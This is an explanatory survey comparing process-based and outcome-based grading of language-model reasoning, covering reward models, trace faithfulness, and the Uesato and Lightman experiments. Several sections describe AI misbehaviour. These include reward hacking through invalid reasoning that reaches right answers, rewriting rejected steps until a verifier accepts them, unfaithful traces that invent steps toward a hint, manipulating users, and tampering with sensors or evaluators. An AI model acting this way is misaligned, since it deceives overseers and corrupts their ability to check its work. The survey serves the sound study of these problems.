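# Measuring process quality and outcome quality in evaluations of AI reasoning

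## What it means to grade the answer and to grade the reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some working before they answer a hard question. Evaluators can grade the answer, the working, or both. Outcome grading scores only the final answer or end result, while process grading scores the steps or actions that led to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), both about mathematics problems, gave the distinction its present form. Developers now use both kinds of grading to test and train models.

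The grade for an answer can differ from the grade for the reasoning behind it. A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out both 6s and write 1/4. The answer is right, but crossing out digits is not a legitimate operation. It would also turn 17/74, which is about 0.23, into 1/4. Apart from trivial cases like 10/20, it gives the right answer for only four two-digit fractions smaller than one: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

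| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16/64: divide top and bottom by 16, get 1/4 | 16/64: cancel the sixes, get 1/4 |
| Wrong answer | 16/64: divide by 16, get 1/4, but the answer key has a misprint | 17/74: cancel the sevens, get 1/4 |

A derivation that is correct in every line, including the last, cannot end in a wrong answer, so the bottom-left cell has entries only when the question or the key is faulty. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that picked it would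 have lost the mark however good its physics was.

After dropping or correcting the faulty questions, Yeadon and colleagues had three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each solve the remaining 79. This produced 237 traces, where a trace is the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the steps.

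Such counts give two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems answered wrongly, here 83 of 237 attempts, or 35%. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step, here 24 of 154, or 16%. Uesato and colleagues leave wrong answers out of the second rate because a simple answer check already catches those, and they are concerned about the errors it misses.

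Trace error is a slightly crude measure of invalid reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, even in an approach the model tries and then abandons, so a trace with an error can still contain a sound argument. They don't count plausible claims that lack a proof, which means a trace can have a gap in its argument and still be counted as error-free.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) count gaps in reasoning as flaws even when the final answer is right. They sorted the flaws in a small model's right-answered solutions into six kinds. The largest group, with 34 cases, was steps such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, where the omission happened to do no harm. They also found 22 "numerical coincidences", such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64, and 21 "miracle steps", where the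 correct result appears without any derivation. A mathematician would forgive some of these flaws much more readily than others, and the same trace can pass under one set of marking rules and fail under another.

### Who does the marking

A person, a program or another model can grade either answers or steps. Programs are the usual choice for answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers, comparing two strings is enough. A program can also check steps if the argument is written in a formal language such as Lean.

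A reader has to judge reasoning steps written in ordinary prose, and readers disagree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently marked 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. The pilot was small, but it suggests that one person's label for a step is much noisier than a label for an answer.

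Expert readers are also expensive, so models now do much of the process grading. A model grader is a language model asked to grade another model's work, with or without a rubric, which lists what to reward and what to penalise. Mang and colleagues built a grader that scores the whole trace against a rubric specific to the problem. A trained reward model learns its standards from a large set of labelled examples, and there are two kinds.

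### How outcome and process reward models work

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem and a finished solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. To train one, developers sample many solutions from a model, compare each final answer with the key, and label the solution correct or incorrect without reading its steps. The ORM of Lightman and colleagues makes a prediction after every token (a word or fragment of a word), and the training target is the same at every token of a solution. Only the prediction at the last token serves as the score. A solution that cancels the sixes is therefore labeled correct at every token, a flaw in the labels that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge.

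A process reward model (PRM) gives a probability for each step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes this as pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ), the probability that step t is correct given the question q and the steps before it. An outcome reward model (ORM) computes a single probability, p = ORM(q, x), for the whole solution x.

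A PRM's labels mark where a solution first goes wrong. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first step that either states something incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. They labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling after that step. If the third step of a five-step solution is wrong and the final answer is wrong too, an ORM trains only on the fact that the solution failed. A PRM trains on the labels correct, correct, incorrect, which also show where it went wrong. If the third step is wrong but the final answer is right, the ORM's label changes to correct while the PRM's labels stay the same.

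Many PRMs train on automatically generated step labels. In the common method, a model completes the solution several times from the end of a given step. If three of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step gets a "soft" label of 0.375, or a "hard" label of correct because at least one attempt succeeded. Luo and colleagues reduced the computation by using a binary search to find the first error. They test the midpoint of a solution first. If any attempt from there succeeds, they search the second half, and otherwise the first half. They repeat this until one step remains, so the number of points to test grows with the logarithm of the solution's length.

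Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that such a label estimates the chance of later reaching the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. The two can differ because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. The labels used to train such a PRM all come from checking answers, even though the PRM appears to grade the process.

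Developers use reward models for selection and training. In best-of-N selection, a model samples N solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem. In training, developers use the scores to choose which behaviour to reinforce. With an ORM, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 complete solutions, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model further on it. With a PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and continued from there until an answer appeared or the solution reached 15 steps. Reinforcement learning with answer rewards, now very common, needs no reward model. It rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check.

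### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution, but a PRM produces one per step. Suppose the five steps of solution A score 0.98, 0.98, 0.30, 0.98 and 0.98, and the five steps of solution B all score 0.80.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Solution kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 0.28 | 0.33 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 | A |
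| Last step | 0.98 | 0.80 | A |

The mean and the last-step rule both keep the solution even though one of its steps is probably wrong. Whether that step counts against the solution therefore depends on the rule for combining scores.

Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they compute by multiplying the step scores. The product penalises length, so sixty steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.30, about the score of solution A, even though no step looks suspicious. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because one error invalidates a proof, although the mean did slightly better in its own tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither product nor minimum makes sense for PRMs whose labels come from sampled completions, because each score already forecasts the final result, the forecasts depend on one another,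 and the last one covers the whole solution. In their experiments, the last-step rule worked best for those PRMs, while product and minimum worked better for PRMs with labels from people or model graders.

The measured differences are often small. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last-step rule with the product on solutions from three small models, and the average accuracies were within a point of each other. These results don't show that the choice of rule is unimportant, because best-of-N accuracy is itself an outcome grade and doesn't penalize a rule for giving a high score to a solution with a bad step but the right answer.

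Even the minimum rule can amount to grading the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four publicly released PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

### Three things called "process"

So far "process" has meant the written trace. For agents (models that run commands and use tools over many turns), it often means the execution record, a log of the agent's messages, its commands and their results. Evaluators can use the record to check claims that they can't verify from the trace alone. If an agent writes that it fitted a statistical model to all 500 patients, the record shows the command and the number of rows that the program loaded.

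People also use "reasoning" for the computation inside the model, the arithmetic on a very large number of internal values that produces each word. Researchers need special tools to reconstruct even part of it. For this reason, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, use separate symbols for the written trace and the underlying state of the solution, and warn that the trace may not faithfully reflect that state. A good mark for the trace is no evidence about the log and only weak evidence about the computation.

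### Valid traces and faithful traces

A trace is valid if its steps derive the answer from the problem. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful trace to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how those factors combined, but they allow it to leave out the rest.

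Neither property implies the other. For a valid account that is not faithful, the standard example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which followed the internal computation of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had got there, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is perfectly good arithmetic, and it is not what the researchers saw happen. (The model gave this account after the answer, so it is not quite a trace in the sense of working written on the way, but the gap between text and computation is the same.)

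Conversely, a trace can be faithful even though the reasoning is invalid, as when a model really does drop matching digits and writes "cancel the sixes". Because a model can itself reason incorrectly, Barez and colleagues do not strictly require sound logic for faithfulness. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for telling faithful traces from unfaithful ones, allow for both mismatches.

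The remaining combinations also occur. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity that matched the intermediate step it wrote, the square root of 64. When Claude was given a hint about the answer to a problem involving the cosine of a large number, it sometimes started from the hint and made up intermediate steps that would lead to it. Such a trace is unfaithful, and it is also invalid if the invented steps are false.

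A competent reader can judge whether a trace is valid by reading it. Judging whether it is faithful usually takes more than reading, though the text sometimes shows that a trace is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that works out the long side of a triangle as 16 and two lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written steps. If a trace is coherent throughout, only experiments on the model can reveal a hidden shortcut. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that mattered.

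### Trust on unfamiliar problems, and gaming

The main practical reason to care how a right answer came about is distribution shift, a difference between the problems a system was trained or tested on and those it meets later. The digit-canceller would get full marks on a test made up of the four lucky fractions. It would get almost any other fraction wrong, as anyone who had read its steps could have predicted. Real cases are less clear-cut, because a model can also reproduce a valid memorised solution and then be unable to solve a new problem.

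A system is trustworthy off-distribution to the extent that, on unfamiliar problems, its answers are right, its traces are valid, and its failures are predictable. Final-answer error and trace error on new problems measure the first two. Its failures are predictable when its low scores or refusals to answer fall on the problems it would have got wrong. Uesato and colleagues measure something close to this when they let a system abstain on some questions and count the errors among the rest. A more accurate system can have less predictable failures. For many purposes, a system that errs on three problems in ten and flags all three is safer to use than one that errs on one in ten and gives no warning.

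Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Mang and colleagues classify right answers from unsound reasoning as reward hacking. Yeadon and colleagues claim only that the two are structurally similar, since both reach an acceptable output through an unacceptable process. Their caution seems right, because a single answer that is correct only because its errors happened to cancel is luck, and it becomes gaming when selection or training favours the trick for raising the score.

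Step scores can also rise without the reasoning getting better. If solution A leaves out its doubtful third step and the grader does not mark down the gap, the product of its step scores rises from 0.28 to 0.92.

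## What theory predicts about the two kinds of grading

### How often a right answer hides invalid reasoning

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems of similar difficulty, and a share v of its traces is valid. The valid traces all end in the right answer. An invalid trace also ends there with probability g, through a lucky guess, a remembered result or an error that happens to do no damage. Among the right answers, the share that hides invalid reasoning is then

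(1 − v)g / (v + (1 − v)g)

If g = 0.1 and v = 0.6, then 600 of every 1,000 traces are valid, and 40 of the 400 invalid ones reach the right answer. So 40 of the 640 right answers (6%) come from invalid reasoning. If the problems are harder and v is only 0.1, 90 of the 190 right answers (47%) do. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of valid reasoning on harder problems, for the same reason that a positive medical test is weaker evidence of a disease when the disease is rare.

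These illustrative numbers depend on the assumptions that the answer key is correct, that every trace is clearly valid or invalid, and that g stays constant as v falls. The last assumption is the weakest, since a guess rarely matches a long free-form answer and g may well shrink on harder problems. But g would have to drop from 0.1 to about 0.007 to keep the hidden share at 6% while v falls from 0.6 to 0.1. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where blind guessing gives g = 0.25, the hidden share at v = 0.1 is 69%.

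The physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues marked give a rough estimate of g. Of the 107 traces that had an error or a wrong answer, 24 reached the right answer, so g is about 0.22. This estimate is probably too high, because some of those 24 contain a sound argument alongside an abandoned false start.

Training on answers has the same problem. At v = 0.1 and g = 0.1, if a developer trains on every solution with a right answer, nearly half of those solutions are invalid.

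### What a step checker throws away

A checker that reads the steps could remove those solutions, but the longer a valid solution is, the more likely the checker is to reject it by mistake. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and a solution passes only if every step passes, then a valid 50-step solution passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The checker therefore rejects 64% of valid solutions at 50 steps, compared with 18% at 10 steps and 98% at 200. To reject no more than 5% at 50 steps, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

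Independence is a pessimistic assumption. False alarms probably cluster in practice, because a checker trained on one style of notation may reject every step written in another. If all the false alarms fell on the same 2% of solutions, the checker would wrongly reject only those.

Missed errors matter as well. Suppose that v and g are both 0.1, that each invalid trace has exactly one wrong step in 50, and that the checker catches it 80% of the time whether or not the answer is right. Out of 1,000 solutions:

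| Rule for keeping a solution | Valid ones kept (of 100) | Invalid ones kept (of 900) | Invalid share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| Every step passes | 36 | 67 | 65% |
| Both | 36 | 7 | 16% |

With these numbers, the step checker alone does worse than the answer key, and the two together do much better than either. In general, an answer key multiplies the odds that the reasoning is invalid by g, and a step checker multiplies them by roughly m, its chance of missing the flaw in an invalid trace. Step checking is therefore the better filter when m is smaller than g. This comparison doesn't apply to open research problems, because they have no answer key.

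Errors compound differently when a step score steers a solution as the model writes it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses scorers that estimate from a partial text how well the finished text will do. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the only rule is that *c* must not appear. The scorer is accurate except that it overrates any text ending in *a* by a small factor. If that factor is 1.1, the model picks *a* 52% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 letters it has written about 5,240 *a*'s. An accurate scorer would have led to about 5,000, give or take 50, so the two scorers' typical outputs hardly overlap. Every string still obeys the rule, but the error changes which correct strings the model tends to write.

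Rohatgi and colleagues' other example is more worrying for reasoning. The scorer is exactly right but one step late, so its score for a step doesn't depend on that step and can't help in choosing it. The score at the next step does help show that the previous one was bad. They use this in an algorithm that sometimes erases steps and goes back, and they prove that for a broad class of scorer errors the damage no longer grows with length.

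### How much data each kind of label needs

Grades can be used for learning as well as for filtering. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from step labels is not much faster than learning from final marks alone. Step labels might be expected to help more, because a final mark on a failed 50-step solution doesn't show which step was wrong.

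In their setting, each step of a solution earns a reward and the outcome label is the sum of those rewards. The learner has a fixed collection of solutions, sampled independently from one model. It can see the steps, but only the total reward. It also has a set of candidate step-reward functions, one of which is the true one. It picks the candidate whose sums best fit the observed totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs any algorithm that needs step rewards. The error in predicting how well some new model will do is at most of order

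H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of labelled solutions, |R| the number of candidate functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a given step in a given state to how often the model that generated the data took it. Algorithms that use true step labels depend on the same C, so step labels can save at most a factor polynomial in H.

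The result is surprising because a fitted function could overrate the first half of every solution, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still match all the totals. Jia and colleagues rule this out for states that many solutions pass through. Solutions reach and leave such a state by various routes, so errors that cancel on one combination of routes show up in the total for another.

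It is doubtful how far this applies to written reasoning. Equivalence "up to polynomial factors" is loose, since a factor of H³ is 125,000 at 50 steps. More seriously, a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, and two solutions rarely share a state after the opening words. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio for entire solutions. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, that ratio is 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion.

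The assumption that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards also fails when invalid reasoning produces a right answer. An answer key gives full marks for cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, but accurate step marks would not add up to that total. The theorem is about learning to obtain a high total, which for an answer key means right answers. It doesn't guarantee that answer labels can teach valid reasoning when invalid steps can also lead to right answers.

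Jia and colleagues left open the case of a learner that gathers its own data as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, again found step and outcome rewards nearly equivalent under a similar coverage condition. They also showed that outcome rewards can be far less efficient even when solutions are only two steps long. In the family of problems they constructed, with d parameters to learn, roughly d² attempts are enough with step rewards, while outcome rewards require a number that grows exponentially in d.

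Some results that seem to contradict Jia and colleagues concern a different learner. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compared learners that see only questions and final answers with learners that also see the full correct chain of steps. With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow with the chain's length at almost any rate, from not at all to linearly. With full chains, it doesn't depend on length. But the chains are an expert's demonstrations, not grades of the learner's own attempts, and the answers-only learner never sees any steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) uses a definition closer to reward-model practice, in which the learner under outcome supervision sees each step but not whether it was correct.

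*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n for chains of n steps with no redundancy. In its case of a legal compliance assistant with 12 reasoning steps, that means about one-fifth as many examples. But each example needs 12 labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is about two and a half times higher. Whether step labels are worth using therefore depends on what a label costs.

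### Step rewards hidden in answer rewards

The two kinds of training also overlap. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning with answer rewards, samples a group of solutions to one problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when solutions in a group begin with the same words, GRPO is equivalent to giving the shared opening a step reward equal to the average reward of the solutions that share it.

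In the paper's example, six solutions earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Solutions with that opening average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely even though it led to the best solution.

The proof assumes one update per batch and a common variant of the method that weights all tokens equally. Sullivan and Koller also checked how often openings overlap in practice, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six had no overlap. Some of the overlaps may be just a few words long, though the shared portion grew during training.

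These implicit step rewards are still averages of answer rewards, so, like step labels from sampled completions, they measure only progress towards the right answer.

A score meant to measure progress can rank routes differently depending on whether it adds up the model's chances of success after each step or the changes in those chances. Suppose the chance of success at the start of a problem is 0.5. On route A, the first step raises it to 0.9 and the next leaves it there. On route B, the first step lowers it to 0.2, because the model usually makes mistakes afterwards, but the best next step raises it to 1. Adding up the chances after each step gives 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so training on that sum favours the worse route. Adding up the changes gives 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, which correctly ranks B higher. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the changes preserves the best policy, while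 rewarding the chances themselves can produce a policy that falls short by at least a third of the full reward.

Training on answers alone may still teach a grader something about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a grader that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a solution is right and is rewarded only for the prediction. If its predictions are accurate, its thoughts must carry information about which steps are correct, provided that the outcome depends tightly on the steps and no superficial feature of the solution reveals the outcome. A high g breaks the first condition because a solution with a wrong step then often still reaches the right answer.

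### Equal scores, different behaviour

None of this theory covers unfamiliar problems very well, because models that score the same on familiar problems can still differ on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out test data but differ in other ways. They trained sets of models that were identical except for the random seed. For example, models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina scored alike on the usual test but differently on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The usual test can't reveal such a difference, and neither can a larger test of the same kind.

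A process score partly avoids this problem. Steps carry more information per problem than answers do, so fewer models tie. For example, the model that cancels digits no longer ties with one that divides properly. A model that recalls valid solutions can still tie with one that works them out. How often valid reasoning fails under a shift can't be derived from theory, so it has to be measured.

Training data also doesn't fully determine a learned step grader. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses a candidate verifier that agrees with all the labelled traces. With a million candidates, about 370 labelled traces are enough to make it 99% likely that the chosen verifier errs on at most 5% of new traces. This guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the training data.

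They also analyse a cautious alternative that accepts a trace only if every candidate consistent with the data accepts it. As long as the true verifier is among the candidates, this rule never accepts a faulty trace, even on an unfamiliar problem. In effect, it abstains when equally good verifiers disagree, which is about the best possible response to underspecification. However, the data it needs can grow with the number of candidates (a million here), while the data an ordinary learner needs grows with the logarithm of that number (about 14). The guarantee that it accepts most correct traces also holds only for problems like those in training, so it may reject every trace on unfamiliar problems.

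### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is not optimised for the grader's score. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. A learned reward model's score is true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest-scoring output favours large positive errors as well as high quality. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, error makes up on average half of the top score's lead over the mean.

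That alone would only slow progress, but rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose one solution in a thousand contains a flaw that the grader mistakes for excellent work. The chance of drawing at least one such solution is 1% with 10 samples and 84% with 1,860, the largest number that Lightman and colleagues sampled per problem. If one is drawn, best-of-N selection will tend to choose it.

The argument applies to step scores as much as to answer scores, because a PRM is also a learned proxy. Step scores may even be easier to exploit, since they show which step the grader rejected. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that rewrites a rejected step until the verifier accepts it. If the verifier misses 20% of wrong steps, independently at each attempt, it has a 67% chance of accepting at least one of five wrong rewrites. The rewritten traces are also unlike the training data, so the verifier's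 guarantee no longer applies to them.

An exact answer check avoids this kind of error about the answer, but it is still a proxy for valid reasoning. Training against it reinforces whatever reaches the right answer, so it can raise g along with v. How far models exploit either kind of score in practice has to be measured.

### The safety case for supervising process

By 2022 some alignment researchers were arguing on these grounds that developers should supervise process rather than outcomes. Part of their argument is that outcome data for long-term tasks, such as research planning or policy advice, are expensive or don't exist. Nobody can wait a century to see whether a plan for storing nuclear waste works, so any trust in the plan has to come from the reasoning behind it.

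Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they optimise for evaluations that stand in for it. A sufficiently capable system trained on results may find it easier to raise its evaluation by tampering with sensors or corrupting the institutions that evaluate it. If people instead approve each step because they understand what it contributes, the system is not rewarded for a step towards tampering just because the step worked.

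This protection holds only if approval does not depend on results. A process reward model whose labels come from sampled completions does not meet this condition, because it rewards whatever tends to lead to a good final score. The safety argument therefore gives little support to many systems that developers describe as process-supervised.

The strongest objection to process supervision is that it reduces capability. Its advocates concede that a system optimised as a whole for one metric will almost always outperform a system of separately understood parts on that metric, and that this happened in both computer vision and language processing. A supervisor who approves only steps that people understand will also reject good steps that they don't. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, trained partly on the results of games against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move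 that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. A human supervisor approving moves one at a time might well have rejected that move. If the loss in capability is large, competition will push developers back to grading outcomes.

Two points partly answer this objection. Developers can reuse a well-understood component across many applications, which makes it cheaper, and operators have reasons to avoid systems that fail unpredictably in new conditions. Critics answer that a system of thousands of individually sensible parts can be just as hard to predict. The original objection seems strongest in games and other areas where results are easy to check and hard to fake. It is much weaker for the nuclear waste plan, because there are no results to optimise.

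### What theory cannot decide

In theory, the choice of filter depends on how m compares with g, but the theory doesn't give either value. Both probably change with difficulty. A harder problem may make a lucky answer less likely and a wrong step harder to spot, and which effect is larger depends on the problems, the model and the grader. The data theorems also depend on coverage, which can't be determined from a model's test score.

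The table above also assumed that the checker catches 80% of wrong steps whether or not the answer is right. The rate may be lower when the answer is right, because an error subtle enough to leave the answer intact may also be harder to catch. Combining the two grades would then help less than the 16% suggests. Testing this requires solutions whose errors are already known, because researchers planted them or experts found them.

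## Training experiments that compare answer labels with step labels

One way to compare answer labels with step labels is to train similar models on each type and measure how well they perform. This tests how the labels affect training, but not whether a process score is the better way to evaluate a finished model. Similarly, line-by-line corrections could be the best way to teach algebra even if marking only the answers on an exam ranked pupils as well as marking their working.

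### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of answer labels and step labels, using a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K word problems. Their best system got 12.7% of the problems wrong, so the figures are now out of date. The study remains useful because people checked the steps in ten systems' solutions that had correct answers.

The researchers trained on steps by having the model imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. They trained on answers alone by putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt, sampling 96 attempts at each problem, training the model on the attempts with the right answer, and repeating the cycle. The five examples are the only information about steps that this method uses. Its labels are one to four tokens per problem, while a worked solution has hundreds. The researchers trained some systems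 by imitation first, then on answers or reward-model scores.

Training the PRM also required labels on the model's own solutions. Annotators marked 1,560 of them, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because the dataset was small, Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned their trained ORM on the step labels to produce the PRM.

At test time, every system generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a reward model selected one.

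| Training | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
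| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Systems trained only on answers and systems trained by imitation had similar final-answer error, but the answers-only systems had much higher trace error. One solution that the researchers picked as a bad example has correct arithmetic but includes the explanation that "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues contrast a trace error of 12.4%, which they call the best for training directly on final answers, with 3.8% for their best process-based method. This contrast is somewhat misleading as evidence about the choice of reward, because only the 3.8% system began by imitating worked solutions. A system that imitated worked solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%, so the worked solutions seem to have mattered more than the choice of reward afterwards. Even without them, training on scores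 from an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) instead of on final answers reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

The trace error rates are also very uncertain. Two annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers per system. The low end of each rate's range counts only the traces that both annotators marked as faulty, and the high end counts those that either did. The ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. The annotators agreed on 87% of traces, but most traces were fine, so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. The paper prints five randomly chosen "trace errors", one of which the researchers considered correct. An annotator had marked it down for a blank line.

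#### Why the ORM agreed with step labels

The ORM in this study made a prediction after every step. It was trained on answer labels, but its predictions matched those labels only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the annotators' step labels.

This pattern is partly expected. When a solution starts well and fails later, all of its steps carry the answer label "incorrect", but an ORM can't predict the later mistake from the correct early steps. This can't fully explain the pattern, which also appeared at the last step, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right and some earlier step is wrong. However, the validation set had only 162 solutions, so the last-step comparison probably depends on only a few cases.

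Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They point out that choosing solutions with the ORM instead of a majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, so an ORM that scored solutions only by their answers could not have produced this drop.

They also warn against generalising from school mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer (*g* is small), so answer labels carry much the same information as step labels. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. An ORM trained on those outcomes would learn to give manipulation high scores.

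#### Abstaining, and a test on pre-algebra

The systems with lower trace error also failed more predictably. Uesato and colleagues let each system decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution had the lowest reward-model score. Final-answer error on the remaining problems fell about fivefold for the imitation-trained model with the PRM, from 14.1% to 2.7%, and threefold for the answers-only model. A reward model's confidence may be more reliable when the steps are usually sound, but the researchers say this needs more investigation.

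The kind of training made no visible difference on less familiar problems. Uesato and colleagues tested six of the systems, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Final-answer error ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%. The lower figure comes from the results table; the text gives 64.6% for the same system. With majority voting, the answers-only model got 65.7% wrong and the imitation-trained model 67.6%, even though the answers-only model had far higher trace error on GSM8K. This is some evidence against a large benefit from lower trace error, but the margin of error on each figure is nearly four points, so it is not evidence that training on answers generalises better. Nobody checked the steps of the pre-algebra solutions, so their trace error might still have differed.

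### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, and trained and tested on MATH. They kept the solution-writing model fixed and compared only how well different reward models chose among its solutions.

Annotators for the PRM800K dataset labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers deliberately selected mostly misleading solutions. They repeatedly retrained the process reward model and looked for solutions that it rated highly but that had a wrong answer, since it must have missed at least one mistake in each. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in a right answer. The annotators also saw the correct final answer while they worked. The step labels therefore depend partly on the answer key, which influenced both the choice of solutions and the marking.

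The process reward model (PRM), trained on step labels, picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome reward model (ORM), trained on answer labels, did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not fair. They trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, so its training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and very different in composition.

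#### The controlled experiment

To compare the labels fairly, they needed the same solutions with both kinds of label, and human annotation on that scale was too expensive. They therefore used the large PRM to label training data for much smaller models, which had received about 200 times less computation in pretraining. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

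- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it considered wrong;
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

The reward models trained on step labels were best at choosing solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large process reward model (PRM) came second, and those trained on answer checks came last.

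The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label comes from solutions that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. The answer check accepts these solutions, while the large PRM can reject them because it evaluates each step. Lightman and colleagues call the PRM's whole-solution labels outcome supervision and consider them the more relevant baseline, since many fields have fewer right answers with bad reasoning than MATH does. However, these labels still grade the process, because each pass-or-fail label depends on every step in the solution.

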